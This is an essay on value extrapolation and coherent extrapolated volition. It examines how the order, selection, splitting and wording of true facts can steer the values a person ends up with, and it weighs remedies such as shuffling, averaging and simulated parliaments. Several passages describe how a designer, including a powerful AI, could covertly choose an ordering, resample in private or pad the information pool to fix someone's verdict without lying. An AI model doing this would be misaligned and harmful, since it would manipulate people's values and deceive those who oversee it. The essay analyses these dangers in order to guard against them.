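# Candidate neutral procedures for informing people when their values are extrapolated

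## Why the way people are informed can change what they turn out to value

Value extrapolation means trying to work out what a person would want under improved conditions, such as knowing more or thinking for longer. People do this in small ways every day. In an example from Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an article on a wiki about making artificial intelligence (AI) serve human purposes, a friend asks for orange juice, but the refrigerator holds only lemonade, so the host brings that instead. Philosophers have used more ambitious versions of the idea to define what is good for a person. Some writers on AI have proposed that a very powerful system should act on what people would want if they knew more, since what they ask for may rest on mistakes.

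Any such scheme needs a way to give the missing knowledge to the person, or to a model of the person. An exposure procedure is the rule that determines which information they meet, in what order and in what form. The designer is whoever chooses or runs the procedure, human or AI, and the verdict is what the person values or prefers at the end. Two exposure procedures that use only true statements may still lead to different verdicts, and when they do, a designer can influence what the person ends up wanting without lying.

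### From a single fact to an education

A well-known scheme of this kind is coherent extrapolated volition, which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) as the initial goal for a superhuman AI. He begins with an easy case. Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky uses the word "volition" for the sense in which Fred still wants box B, and he gives several reasons for thinking that handing over box A would not help Fred. Fred would be disappointed, and he would predictably wish he had chosen otherwise. He wanted the box with the diamond in it and asked for box A only because he guessed it was the right one. If he had known which box held the diamond, he would have asked for box B.

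All these tests give the same answer, so people skip the extrapolation and say that Fred wants box B. It also makes little difference how Fred learns the truth. Somebody could tell him, write him a note, or open the lid. There is only one fact to convey, so there is no order to choose, and Fred already had the desire that the fact helps him satisfy.

Yudkowsky then makes Fred a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI, and asks what he would want the code of a benevolent AI to look like. To have any view on this, Fred would need whole disciplines that his people lack, new skills, and answers to moral questions he does not yet know how to ask. He might also need to become more intelligent. A crash course would take years, and Yudkowsky grants that it would have no unique result. Different "Everett branches" of Fred, the parallel continuations of his life on the many-worlds reading of quantum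 mechanics, would probably write different AIs. Yudkowsky wonders whether today's Fred would even recognise these later Freds as himself.

The branches all begin with the same man, so any differences between them arise along the way. They can still agree on some things. Yudkowsky points out that Fred, who does not know what a paperclip or a solar system is, would still not want an AI to fill the solar system with paperclips, and presumably nearly every educated Fred would agree. But the way Fred is educated greatly affects his answer to the question he was asked.

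Yudkowsky has three terms for what can go wrong here, which he calls ad hoc:

- *Spread* is unpredictability in what the extrapolated person would want. Someone might have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, depending on things that are random, unknown or too hard to compute.
- *Muddle* is self-contradiction. Someone who would not want the banana if he got it, and would complain indignantly if he did not, is muddled about bananas.
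- *Distance* measures how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as he is now, and how firm the steps leading to it were. At a short distance he would readily agree once he heard the explanation. At a medium distance he would need long education and argument first. At a long distance he would find the wish incomprehensible.

These quantities limit what the AI may do. Yudkowsky wants it to act on people's extrapolated wishes where those wishes converge. These are the wishes people would have if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they hope to be, and had matured together. Where spread is large, the AI should keep options open and wait. Where spread and muddle together are too great, it should leave the question undecided and call a programmer, or shut down in an orderly way, rather than guess. Distance and spread should also weaken a positive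 instruction much faster than they weaken a warning.

This is a partial safeguard against the influence of how Fred is informed. If an AI educated many simulated Freds by different routes and found that they disagreed, it would count the disagreement as spread and hold back. But an AI that took Fred through only one syllabus would get one answer and no sign of disagreement. Spread as Yudkowsky describes it also differs from the dependence of a verdict on the order of lessons. His examples involve variables that nobody sets, whereas a designer sets the order of the lessons and can use what would otherwise be noise to control the verdict. Distance makes this control harder to detect. Fred can check for himself that box B has the diamond, but he cannot check the code of an AI that only an educated version of him could write.

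Yudkowsky worried about the power of designers and thought that the programmers of such an AI deserve no larger vote than anyone else. He wanted the first version of the extrapolation to determine what sort of extrapolation people would prefer, so that this could remove the programmers' errors. But he accepted that somebody has to choose where this process starts. If the first version's answers depend on how it informs people, its answer about which extrapolation they would prefer may depend on that too.

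The later restatement on Arbital considers someone who prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. One way to help is to work out what this person would ask for after learning about preference reversals and about their own circular preferences. The article concedes that the answer might vary wildly with how exactly one explains the concept. In that case it recommends the simpler approach of giving them the topping they would choose from all three at once, giving them the one they would most enjoy, or letting them order for themselves. These fallbacks work well for pizza, but it is less clear what the fallback would be for a question such as whether to abolish an industry, where the person has no settled taste to consult and the learning was meant to supply the answer.

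The designer of a syllabus can leave out some influences that seem illegitimate, but has to present the facts in some order. A companion article, Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, uses standards that the person would endorse to separate valid arguments from arguments that merely change people's minds. Its extreme example of mere mind-changing is a rotating pattern of pixels that hacks the brain, which a designer could leave out. Yudkowsky's *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement*, a blog post on how people can be wrong about their own values, gives a subtler example. Bob grew up a Christian and now regards that influence on his moral views as invalid, but it still tips the balance, without his noticing, when he weighs up abortion. His conclusion therefore does not really follow from the considerations he accepts. Having happened to read one fact before another looks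 like the same kind of influence, since few people would offer it as a reason for a moral view.

### Theories that define the good by full information

The idea that a better-informed self has authority is older than its use in AI. Full-information theories, as Loeb (1995) calls them, identify what is good for a person with what that person would want if fully informed. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick considered an early version in *Methods of Ethics*, in which a person's good over his whole future is what he would desire now if he could accurately foresee, and picture well enough, where each course open to him leads. In the 1970s, Richard Brandt proposed a test he called cognitive psychotherapy, in which a person repeatedly and vividly brings relevant information to bear on a desire, at an appropriate time, to see whether the desire survives. Peter Railton asks what someone with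 complete and vivid knowledge, and no errors of reasoning, would want his actual self to want. In a thought experiment quoted in *Facts, Values, and Norms*, Metapsychology's review of Railton's essays, a person A becomes the fully informed A+, who then advises A. Murphy (1999) notes that Brandt requires only established facts, while Sidgwick and Railton require full information, and that only Railton asks for a desire about desires. Rosati (1995) nonetheless groups all three with John Rawls under the name "Ideal Advisor" views.

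These definitions mostly describe a person who already has the information. Brandt's comes closest to describing a procedure, and it includes a clause about timing. Sidgwick had noticed that experience can change the person judging. He asked what someone would desire now with perfect foresight, because some kinds of conduct alter what people tend to want, so a man may end his life as a contented pig and feel no loss. The man's contentment would be poor evidence that he had chosen well. A similar doubt applies to someone who finishes a course of instruction pleased with the values it gave her.

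### Ideal reasoners and real ones

There is one kind of learner for whom order makes no difference. An ideal Bayesian reasoner starts with a probability for every possibility and revises it by conditioning: on learning that E1 is true, she discards the possibilities in which E1 is false and rescales the rest. Her new probability for a hypothesis H is

P(H | E1) = P(H and E1) / P(E1).

If she then learns E2, she applies the same rule to her new probabilities. The factor P(E1) appears above and below the line and cancels, which leaves

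P(H and E1 and E2) / P(E1 and E2).

Swapping E1 and E2 changes nothing in this expression. As an invented example, a list contains 100 equally likely possibilities, and H holds in 50 of them. E1 holds in 40, and H in 30 of those. E2 holds in 30, and H in 12 of those. Both E1 and E2 hold in 10, and H in 6 of those. A reasoner who learns E1 first goes from 50% to 75% and then to 60%. One who learns E2 first goes from 50% to 40% and then to 60%. They disagree sharply after the first step but end at the same probability because both have ruled out the same 90 possibilities.

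If her desires also stay fixed, so that her preferences change only when her beliefs do, then her verdict depends on the order of the facts no more than her beliefs do. A designer who must eventually tell her everything in a given set of facts gains nothing by choosing their order. However, the order may itself carry information. If she sees that the speaker chose to begin with the plight of fish farmers, she may infer something about the speaker's sympathies. A different opening would have given her different evidence, so she could reach a different conclusion without reasoning badly.

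People depart from this model in several ways, and not all of them are failings. Their attention runs out, so they may spend ten minutes on the first item and only glance at a later one. What they have just learned affects how they interpret the next thing. Someone who has been reading about pain in fish will probably see the death rate on a fish farm as a measure of suffering, while someone who has been reading about farm incomes may see the same figure as lost stock. Their concerns also change as they read. A reader who comes to care about fish in the first hour has a new reason to look for certain facts in the second, and to care about them.

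Changes of concern are the hardest to treat as mere error, because they are much of what extrapolation is for. A Bayesian begins with a complete list of possibilities and a fixed set of desires, but the second Fred has neither. He cannot assign a probability to an answer when he does not understand the question, and nobody would put him through years of education on the assumption that his desires should stay the same. Telling him to reason like a Bayesian is therefore not enough to remove his dependence on order.

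### Choosing the path

Order can matter even when none of this psychology is at work. In *A Model of Path-Dependence in Decisions over Multiple Propositions* (2002), Christian List took a person whose initial inclinations stay fixed throughout, let that person use only valid logic, and worked out when the sequence of questions would still affect the conclusions. In his example, somebody is inclined to accept each of these claims when considering it alone:

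- Young people should be free to plan their own lives after leaving school.
- If they should be free in this way, compulsory national service is unjustifiable.
- Compulsory national service reduces youth crime.
- If it reduces youth crime, it is justifiable.
- Compulsory national service is justifiable.

The person considers the claims one at a time and follows a rule that List calls "priority to the past". If the claims already accepted settle the new one, the person follows them over any initial inclination about it. Otherwise the person goes with the initial inclination.

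Suppose the two claims about freedom come first. They imply that national service is unjustifiable, so the person rejects it despite being inclined to accept it. The person then accepts that national service reduces crime, and so has to deny that reducing crime would justify it. Now suppose the two claims about crime come first. They imply that national service is justifiable, so the person accepts it. The person then accepts that freedom would rule out national service, and so has to deny that young people should have that freedom. The two orders lead the same person to opposite conclusions, and each set of conclusions is consistent.

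List proves that this can happen for a given claim if and only if some of the things the person is initially inclined to accept imply the claim and others imply its denial. He calls this a violation of strong consistency with respect to the claim. In a milder form of path-dependence, one sequence leads the person to accept a claim and another leaves it undecided. This happens when the person's inclinations are consistent but incomplete, so that the person is not inclined to accept everything that follows from them. People are immune to both forms if they are never inclined to accept both a claim and its negation, and are inclined to accept every consequence of what they accept. List leaves open the empirical question of how many people meet this standard. It is a high standard, and anyone with an unnoticed conflict between two principles fails to meet it.

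Whoever chooses the path in such a case may be able to choose the conclusion. List calls this manipulation by agenda setting. The manipulator needs enough knowledge of the person's inclinations and enough computing power to find the right sequence, but doesn't have to lie or introduce new information. These requirements are hard for a human adviser to meet, but would be much easier for the AI that Yudkowsky imagines, which might work from a complete readout of Fred's brain.

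The problem gets worse when people decide together, as they must in any scheme for extrapolating the values of humankind. In another of List's examples, a government of three must decide whether to spend more on education, health and defence. Each member wants to raise two of the three budgets, a different pair in each case, and none wants higher taxes. All agree that raising all three budgets would require higher taxes. If they vote on taxes first, they reject an increase, approve more spending on education and health, and then have to refuse more for defence, although a majority favours it. If they vote on spending first, they approve all three increases and have to raise taxes, although no member wants that. A member who cared most about defence would therefore want to vote on taxes last. The order affects the outcome even though each member's views are consistent. List shows that, under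 the priority-to-the-past rule, no method of combining such views claim by claim can count everyone equally, always reach a decision, and avoid path-dependence for every possible mix of opinions.

The rule that earlier claims win is a strong assumption. It suits a court that follows precedent, or a government that fears breaking a promise, better than a person who is free to reconsider. Someone who notices the clash between freedom and crime prevention may reopen the earlier question. List also mentions the opposite rule, priority to the present, under which the newest claim overrides earlier ones. Order can still affect the result under either rule, though a person who weighed all the claims together might avoid its influence.

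The order in which someone learns facts can change her conclusion even when all the facts are true, because the principles she uses to draw conclusions from them can conflict. Suppose someone is inclined to think that fish farming should end if fish feel pain, and also that it should continue if poor communities depend on it. Suppose too that fish do feel pain and poor communities do depend on fish farming. If she is told about the pain first and invited to draw a conclusion, she decides against fish farming. When she later learns that communities depend on it, she accepts this but denies that it is reason enough to continue. If she learns the facts in the opposite order, she decides in favour of fish farming, and later accepts that fish feel pain but denies that this is reason enough to stop. Either way, she ends up knowing both facts and her beliefs are consistent, so an examiner who looked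 only at her final views would find nothing wrong.

### The card example

We can compare procedures using a small model with invented numbers. Ana is considering whether society should phase out fish farming. Four cards are available to her, each stating a true fact. Each card has a number, which is positive if the card moves her towards supporting a phase-out and negative if it moves her towards opposing one.

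| Card | What it covers | Effect on Ana |
|---|---|---|
| A | Fish feel pain | +4 |
| B | People depend on farmed fish for food and income | −4 |
| C | Death rates on farms | +2 |
| D | What would replace farmed fish | −3 |

The first card Ana reads counts fully, and each later card counts half as much as the one before. Her verdict is the total. A procedure draws from a set of true items called its pool. At first the pool holds only A, B and C, which can be ordered in six ways.

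| Order | Calculation | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A-C-B | 4 + 1 − 1 | +4 |
| C-A-B | 2 + 2 − 1 | +3 |
| A-B-C | 4 − 2 + 0.5 | +2.5 |
| C-B-A | 2 − 2 + 1 | +1 |
| B-A-C | −4 + 2 + 0.5 | −1.5 |
| B-C-A | −4 + 1 + 1 | −2 |

Ana reads the same three true cards in every row, so her verdicts differ only because of the order in which she reads them. This is called an order effect. A designer who wants fish farming to end will choose the order A-C-B, which gives a verdict of +4, while one who wants it to continue will choose B-C-A, which gives −2. The gap between the highest and lowest verdicts a designer could produce is called the steering range. Here it is 6, which is enough to move Ana from one side of the question to the other.

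Much of this depends on the halving. If each later card counted for 90% of the one before, the same two orders would give about +2.6 and +1.0. The steering range would shrink to about 1.5, and Ana would favour phasing out fish farming whatever the order. In general, if each card counts for a fraction r of the one before, the range is 8(1 − r²), and the designer can reverse the verdict only if r is below about 0.78. Order decides this question when Ana's attention falls off steeply and her considerations are nearly balanced, but the model gives no reason to think that it decides every question.

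Halving also assumes that earlier items weigh more, but experiments on order effects have found that later items sometimes do. Suppose the last card counts fully and each earlier one counts half as much as the one after it. Then A-C-B gives −2 and B-C-A gives +4. The steering range is still 6, but the two designers would have to swap orders. Someone who doesn't know which pattern Ana follows can still shift her verdict by as much as before, but can't choose the direction.

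The model leaves out much of how people learn. Each card has a fixed effect, so reading about pain never changes how Ana interprets the death rates, and she never acquires a concern that she lacked at the start. She cannot go back to a card or ask for one that nobody has written. We can't assume that the steering range of 6 is typical of real people, for whom it might be much smaller or, over years of education like Fred's, much larger.

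### What to ask of a procedure

Several kinds of procedure are meant to keep the designer from choosing how people are informed. One can present information in a random order, or average the results over many orders. Other options are to tell people everything or let them direct the inquiry themselves. One can also appoint opposing advocates who may make only true statements, or fix a curriculum and publish it in advance. Deliberative polls and citizens' assemblies, in which a sample of the public studies and discusses an issue, combine several of these methods.

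A remaining choice is any decision that the procedure leaves to the designer. Shuffling Ana's cards settles their order, but the designer still chose to include A, B and C in the pool and leave out D. That choice matters even to a reader whom order cannot affect, because if every card counts fully, the first three add up to +2 and all four add up to −1. The designer also wrote the cards, and could have put the death rates on two cards instead of one.

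The steering range has to cover everything the designer can still decide, so a procedure that removes one choice may leave the range almost as wide as before. The position of the range matters as well as its width. If one designer can move Ana anywhere between +1 and +7 and another can move her anywhere between −2 and +4, their ranges are equally wide, but only the second designer can change which side she ends up on.

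We can also ask whether the person would object on learning how they were informed. Philosophers disagree about what makes an influence manipulative, and a small steering range does not settle whether the person would object, since someone may resent a small deliberate push more than a large accidental one. Yudkowsky gives great weight to a person's own protest in dealings between humans, holding that a friend should stop claiming to act on Fred's behalf if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees. But the answer can depend on when the person is asked. Whether Ana read about pain or livelihoods first, she may be equally glad afterward that she read in that order. It is better to ask an Ana who knows that both orders were possible and what each would have led her to value.

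## Random and averaged orders

If a designer can push Ana either way by choosing the order of her cards, an obvious remedy is to leave the order to chance. The designer could shuffle the cards once and let Ana read them in that order. An AI with a good enough model of Ana could simulate her reading the cards in many orders and average the verdicts. Or, when there are far more true items than she has time to read, a public lottery could pick the ones she reads. Unlike balancing the order by hand, using chance doesn't require anyone to know whether early or late items influence Ana more.

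### Shuffling, averaging and drawing lots

Four of the six orders of cards A, B and C leave Ana in favour of phasing out fish farming, and two leave her against it. A single shuffle therefore gives her a one-in-three chance of ending up against it. Nobody has steered her, but her verdict still depends on the order of the cards, which she would not accept as a reason. This matters a great deal if an AI is going to consult her once and act on the answer, but less if she is one of thousands of voters who each get their own shuffle, because the effects of order tend to cancel out across the group.

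The shuffle also has to be hard to repeat in secret. If the designer wants Ana to oppose the phase-out, he could shuffle in private until card B comes up first. This would take three attempts on average, and the order he shows her would look like an honest draw. To prevent this, he should publish the cards first and then shuffle them once in front of witnesses.

Averaging removes the luck as well as the choice. Write n for the number of items, π for one particular order of them, and V(π) for the verdict Ana reaches after reading them in that order. There are n! orders (n factorial, or n × (n − 1) × ... × 1), and the average over all of them is

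average verdict = (1/n!) × Σ V(π),

where the sum takes in every order once. Ana's six verdicts add up to 7, so her average is about +1.17. If later cards counted more with her than earlier ones, each order would swap verdicts with its reverse and the average would stay the same.

Over all the orders, each card comes first, second and third equally often, so each gets the same average weight, (1 + 0.5 + 0.25)/3, or about 0.58. The effects of the three cards sum to +2, and multiplying by this weight gives an average of about 1.17. In this model the average always falls on the same side as the verdict of a reader who gives every card its full weight. That might not hold for someone whose reading of one card changed how she interpreted the next, though the formula would still give her an average.

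The formula resembles the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing the proceeds of a joint project. Each person's share is the average amount they add when they join, taken over every possible order of joining. Unlike the proceeds of the finished project, Ana's total depends on the order, but we can still divide her average among the cards in the same way. Card A contributes +2.33, card B −2.33 and card C +1.17.

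With more than a few items, nobody can work through all the orders. Twenty items can be ordered in about 2.4 × 10^18 ways, and a computer that simulated a million readings a second would need about 77,000 years to try them all. It would have to take a random sample instead. Ana's six verdicts have a standard deviation of about 2.25, so the average of 100 sampled orders has a standard error of 2.25/√100, or about 0.2, which is small enough to show that her average is above zero. The error depends on how much the verdicts vary and on the sample size, and hardly at all on the number of possible orders, so a pool of twenty items may not need a larger sample than a pool of three.

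When a person doesn't have time to read every item, a lottery can choose which ones she reads. Suppose Ana can read only two of the cards A, B, C and D, and a public draw picks the two and their order. Her verdict could range from −5.5, if she reads B and then D, to +5, if she reads A and then C. The designer cannot choose which verdict she reaches, but chance now affects it more than the order of three cards did. Drawing more cards reduces this effect. The designer would also have to publish a numbered list of the cards in advance and use a draw that he can neither influence nor repeat, such as the result of a state lottery on a date he has already named.

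### The pool and the size of an item

Card D, which describes what would replace farmed fish, is as true as the other cards and moves Ana by −3. The effects of all four cards sum to −1, and averaging over the 24 orders gives −0.47. So a designer who has given up all control over order can still decide which side Ana ends up on by choosing whether to include D.

Suppose the designer has to include A and B because critics would notice if either were missing, but he can include or omit C and D. If he also chooses the order, he can get verdicts from −4.5 (with B-D-A) to +4 (with A-C-B), a range of 8.5. If he has to average over orders, he can get −1.75 by leaving out C or +1.17 by leaving out D, a range of about 2.9. Averaging removes roughly two-thirds of his influence in this example, but he can still make Ana's verdict positive or negative.

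He also decides what counts as one card. Suppose he keeps D but replaces A with two true cards, one on how fish react to injury and one on how painkillers change those reactions, and each moves Ana by +3. The five cards now sum to +1 and the average over their 120 orders is +0.39, so Ana is back in favour of the phase-out. Splitting A into two cards that each moved her by +2 would not have done this, because the sum would still be −1 and the average would be −0.39. The two cards together have to move her by more than 5, whereas A moved her by 4.

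Psychologists have found a similar effect, called the unpacking effect, in judgments of probability. People tend to think an event more likely when its description spells out its parts, so "death from heart disease, cancer or some other natural cause" can seem likelier than "death from a natural cause". The effect is central to Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler's support theory, in which people judge how likely an event is by the strength of the evidence its description brings to mind. The idea that spelling out a harm also makes people care more about it is a further assumption, and the figure of +3 is invented.

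In a lottery, splitting a card in two raises the chance that its topic is drawn, even without unpacking, because the topic then has an extra ticket. If the draw picks two of four cards and one of the four is about pain, Ana has a 50% chance of reading about pain. If the pain card is split in two, making five cards, her chance rises to 70%. The Shapley value has the same weakness. Suppose a project worth 60 needs both an investor and an inventor, so each gets 30. If the inventor's job is split between two people, both essential, each of the three people gets 20, and the inventing side gets 40 in total.

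When the result is close, the designer can also manipulate it by resampling. With all four cards, 100 sampled orders have a standard error of about 0.26 around the true average of −0.47, so roughly one honest sample in thirty will come out positive. A designer who keeps drawing fresh samples will soon get one. This is easy to prevent, though his control of the pool has no comparable remedy. A sample of 10,000 orders would make the error ten times smaller, and he could commit in advance to a single run.

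### How far order moves people

Averaging is worthwhile only if order affects real people's judgments. Much of the evidence on moral judgment comes from trolley problems, in which someone can save five people from a runaway vehicle at the cost of one life. In Switch, a bystander diverts the vehicle onto a side track, where it kills one person. In Push, the bystander shoves someone into its path. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning*, presented such scenarios in different orders to professional philosophers, other academics and non-academics. The blog post *The Instability of Philosophers' Judgments about Hypothetical Moral Scenarios* (Schwitzgebel, 2011) reports the share of each group who rated the two acts as morally equivalent.

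| Group | Switch shown first | Push shown first |
|---|---|---|
| Non-academics | 53% | 68% |
| Academics outside philosophy | 55% | 71% |
| Philosophers | 54% | 73% |
| Philosophers with a PhD and competence in ethics | 50% | 75% |

People have fairly firm views of Push but not of Switch, and those who have just condemned Push tend to judge Switch more harshly to be consistent. Philosophers' judgments were no more stable than other people's.

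Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, then looked for conditions that would weaken the effect. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Participants rated each act from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad), with 4 as neutral. Switch averaged 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second, so the order moved the average from slightly good to slightly bad. When Switch was paired with Push, 24% of participants rated the two acts equally if Switch came first and 45% if it came second.

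Half the participants were told to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case, and had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering. They took about twice as long as the others, but order affected them just as much. It also affected philosophers who said they were experts on these problems, or already had a stable opinion about them, as much as it affected other philosophers. These results count against two simpler remedies, choosing wiser learners and asking them to think harder. They do not show that everyone is unstable, since a change of about 20 percentage points could occur if order affected only a fifth of the participants.

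These experiments may not have measured what matters for extrapolation. Horne and Livengood (2017), in *Ordering effects, updating effects, and the specter of global skepticism*, distinguish genuine ordering effects, which appear in judgments made after someone has seen everything, from updating effects, which appear in judgments made along the way. Someone who judges Switch after thinking about Push may have learned something from Push, and that need not be irrational. They add that perception, memory and testimony are also sensitive to order, so if we distrusted every judgment that order affects, we could trust very little.

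In a later blog post, Schwitzgebel replied that experts on trolley problems were unlikely to learn anything new from a brief questionnaire. He agreed that the existence of an order effect alone proves little, and said the worry depends on how large and how common such effects are. He also pointed to a question at the end of the 2012 study, which asked whether people accepted the doctrine of double effect, the view that it is worse to harm someone as a means than as a side effect. Among philosophers, 62% accepted it if they had seen Switch first and 46% if they had seen Push first. This result did not replicate in the 2015 study, where the figures were 59% and 62%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

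An exposure procedure records a person's judgment at the end, after they have seen every item. The best evidence that order changes moral judgments comes from judgments made before that point, and the evidence about final judgments is weaker. If some of the effect is ordinary learning, asking everyone again after they have seen all the cases may also be better than averaging. People who judge Switch after Push have thought about both cases, while people who judge it first have not, so averaging their answers mixes judgments based on different amounts of thought.

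Research on trials bears more directly on final decisions, but its results are mixed. *Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making* (2025) reviews experiments that varied the order of evidence within a single case. Most found that later evidence counted for more, while others found that earlier evidence did, or found signs of both effects. The paper also reports five new studies in which a total of 1,023 participants decided pairs of life-or-death legal cases in different orders. Answers to one case in a pair tended to stay the same wherever it came, while answers to the other shifted. Sometimes they shifted away from the answer to the preceding case, which a wish to be consistent would not explain. A designer who corrected for order by assuming that it always shifts answers the same way would often make the bias worse, and this is the best argument for randomizing the order.

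The effect also depends on what is at stake and what the experimenter asks. Mihailov, Hannikainen and Wiegmann (2023), in *Sacrificing objects instead of persons*, first repeated the usual finding with 162 people, who thought Switch less acceptable after Push but did not change their view of Push after Switch. The researchers then replaced the potential victims with teacups. When they asked whether someone who broke one cup to save five had violated a household rule against breaking cups, order made no detectable difference. When they asked a separate group what the person should do, answers about the second case moved towards answers about the first, whichever case came first. The paper reports order effects on judgments about rules elsewhere, so the wording of the question cannot be the whole explanation. But the designer of a procedure chooses the question as well as the cards, and averaging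 over orders does not remove the influence of that choice.

Wording can matter more than order. In the 2015 study, philosophers chose between a programme that would certainly save some people from a disaster and a gamble that might save everyone. When the options described how many would die, 79% took the gamble, compared with 32% when equivalent options described how many would be saved. This 47-point gap is about twice the size of the order effect on trolley problems, though the two come from different kinds of question. Averaging over orders of Ana's cards still covers only one set of wordings, unless the designer writes several versions of each card and varies those too.

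### Arguments that need a sequence

A random order may favour one side. The legal review cites work in which the psychologists Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie found that evidence in chronological or story order persuaded people more than evidence in a random order. Suppose the case against phasing out fish farming is a chain of four steps: people would still want fish, boats would catch more wild fish to supply them, wild stocks would shrink, and coastal communities would become poorer. The case in favour consists of four separate facts about how farmed fish suffer. A random order keeps the four steps in sequence only one time in 24. Shuffling does little to weaken the separate facts, so an average over random orders mostly compares a scrambled case against the phase-out with an intact case for it.

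Sometimes the sequence is part of the information. A smile that turns into a frown tells us something different from a frown that turns into a smile, and shuffling the two expressions would lose that difference. Horne and Livengood ask whether a child who sees her mother laugh and then scowl has seen one thing or two, and they admit that they have no answer. The designer of a pool has to choose, because shuffling preserves the order of the two events only if they are on one card, such as "she laughed and then scowled."

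The obvious repair is to put each connected argument on a single card, or to average only over orders that respect prerequisites. Either repair gives the designer back some of the control over order that averaging took away. Suppose he says that readers should know what fish farms provide before they read how many fish die on them, so B must come before C. Three orders qualify, with verdicts of +2.5, −1.5 and −2, and their average is −0.33. If he says instead that death rates make sense only to someone who knows that fish feel pain, A must come before C, and the average is +1.67. Both rules sound like good teaching, but they give Ana opposite verdicts, so the designer can affect the result by choosing which prerequisites to recognise. One could ask for evidence that readers misunderstand a card without its prerequisite, which would at least exclude rules that merely sound sensible.

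### Whose verdict is an average?

The average verdict is +1.17, but none of the six orders gives Ana that verdict. This matters little when verdicts are numbers, since the reader who ends at +1 is close enough, but it is worse when they differ in kind. If half the simulated Anas become devoted to animal rescue and the other half to feeding the poor, all of them might reject a compromise of mild interest in both.

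A version of this problem arises in full-information theories of a person's good. Muehlhauser and Williamson (2013), in *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, ask whether four of David Sobel's objections to these theories also apply to Yudkowsky's proposal for extrapolating what people want. One objection, "too many voices", is that a person's outlook changes over time, so fully informed versions of her from different times may give conflicting advice. Picking one version seems arbitrary, combining their views requires some way of trading them off, and it would take an argument to show that they all agree. The Anas who read the same cards in different orders raise the same difficulty, though they differ in reading order rather than in time.

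Muehlhauser and Williamson respond by proposing a parliament, an idea they take from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. An AI would simulate many versions of a person, starting from different moments of her life and developing along different paths. Some of these versions would sit in the parliament, where they would vote and make trades with one another. None of them would have to live through many lives with amnesia in between, as in another model that Sobel considers. Trading also allows bargains that are impossible when verdicts are averaged one question at a time. For example, an Ana who cares intensely about fish and slightly about farm subsidies could give way on subsidies in return for support on fish.

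They don't claim that the outcome of the vote would define what is good for the person. A theory of what "good" means has to give a plausible answer in every case, but an AI trying to find out what someone values can use a method that is only reasonably accurate. This is a fair reply to Sobel, but it assumes that the person's values are already there to be found. If Ana's values depend on how she learns, there may be no prior fact about them for the parliament to discover.

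Yudkowsky took a similar view in a comment on the post. He found the parliament attractive because it looks like something a computer could carry out, not because it sounds like the ultimate truth about ethics. He denied that there could be too many voices, and in his view there are as many as the available hardware can model. More hardware would help with sampling, because a thousand simulated Anas give a more reliable average than ten. But it does not settle which versions of Ana belong in the sample. If all of them come from a pool without card D, the average will be consistently wrong about an Ana who has read everything.

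Muehlhauser and Williamson themselves worry that choosing members of the parliament at random might lead to "a vote by the mad" if most of the lives a person could lead would drive her insane. The AI would then need some way of deciding who is sane enough to be a member. They also worry that we might have moral obligations to accurate simulations. Three cards can be put in six orders, and it seems fair to count each once, but nobody has a similar natural list of the paths a human life could take. An AI that samples childhoods by country will choose different members from one that samples careers by income, and "at random" does not specify which method to use.

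The designer must also choose a rule for combining the members' views. Suppose a different pool has one strong card worth +7 and two weaker cards worth −3 each. A reader who meets the strong card first ends at +4.75, one who meets it second ends at −0.25, and one who meets it last ends at −2.75. Each result comes from two of the six orders. The average is +0.58, which is in favour, but a majority vote would go against, since four of the six readers end below zero. A designer who is allowed to choose the rule after seeing these figures can therefore decide the outcome.

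Averaging also relies on every reader meaning the same thing by a given number. Muehlhauser and Williamson point out in a note that comparing one person's preferences at different times raises the same difficulty as comparing the well-being of different people. An Ana who spent her first hour reading about pain may rate her support a 4, while another Ana who is equally willing to give up fish would rate it a 2. Counting votes avoids this problem because it ignores strength of feeling.

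Ana's case suggests that someone with many informed selves can still have a determinate informed preference. If each later card counts for 90% of the one before, all six readers favour the phase-out, so neither their number nor the way we combine them affects which side she takes. If each card counts for half of the one before, the readers disagree, but the average is +1.17, the median is +1.75, and the vote is four to two, so any of these rules would put her in favour. With the cards worth +7, −3 and −3, the rules give different answers. Disagreement between selves leaves the side she takes open only when reasonable ways of combining them give different answers, and we can find out how often that happens by trying several.

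Questions with more than two answers are harder. Suppose three informed versions of Ana rank the careers of doctor, farmer and teacher. One ranks them in that order, another prefers farmer to teacher to doctor, and the last prefers teacher to doctor to farmer. A majority prefers doctor to farmer, farmer to teacher, and teacher to doctor, so voting on pairs produces a cycle, and there are no numbers to average. Giving points for first, second and third place doesn't break the cycle, because each career takes each place once and all three tie. The indeterminacy here is real, and simulating more Anas with the same three rankings in equal numbers would not remove it.

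A single average can hide all this. An average of +1.17 could come from six readers who all end near +1, or from Ana's six, whose verdicts run from −2 to +4. Yudkowsky's idea of acting only where people's extrapolated wishes converge requires knowing which is the case, so a procedure that averages should publish the separate verdicts along with the mean. It could also show them to Ana as she is now and let her decide which of her informed selves to trust. She might prefer the Ana who read about livelihoods first, because that Ana seems more familiar. But she would be choosing without the information that made those selves worth consulting, and someone would still have to describe them to her in some order.

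## Telling the person everything

Shuffling Ana's cards doesn't stop the designer from leaving out card D. The obvious way to remove that choice is to require him to show her every true item. He would then select nothing, and nobody could complain afterward that he kept a fact from her.

The rule also prevents the designer's own views about fish farming from affecting which facts the person is told, because he doesn't have to judge which ones matter. Breaches are easy to prove, since one missing fact is enough, whereas a designer who had promised only a "balanced" pool could keep disputing what counts as balanced. For the ideal Bayesian reasoner described earlier, the rule would be sufficient on its own, because the order of the facts makes no difference to her.

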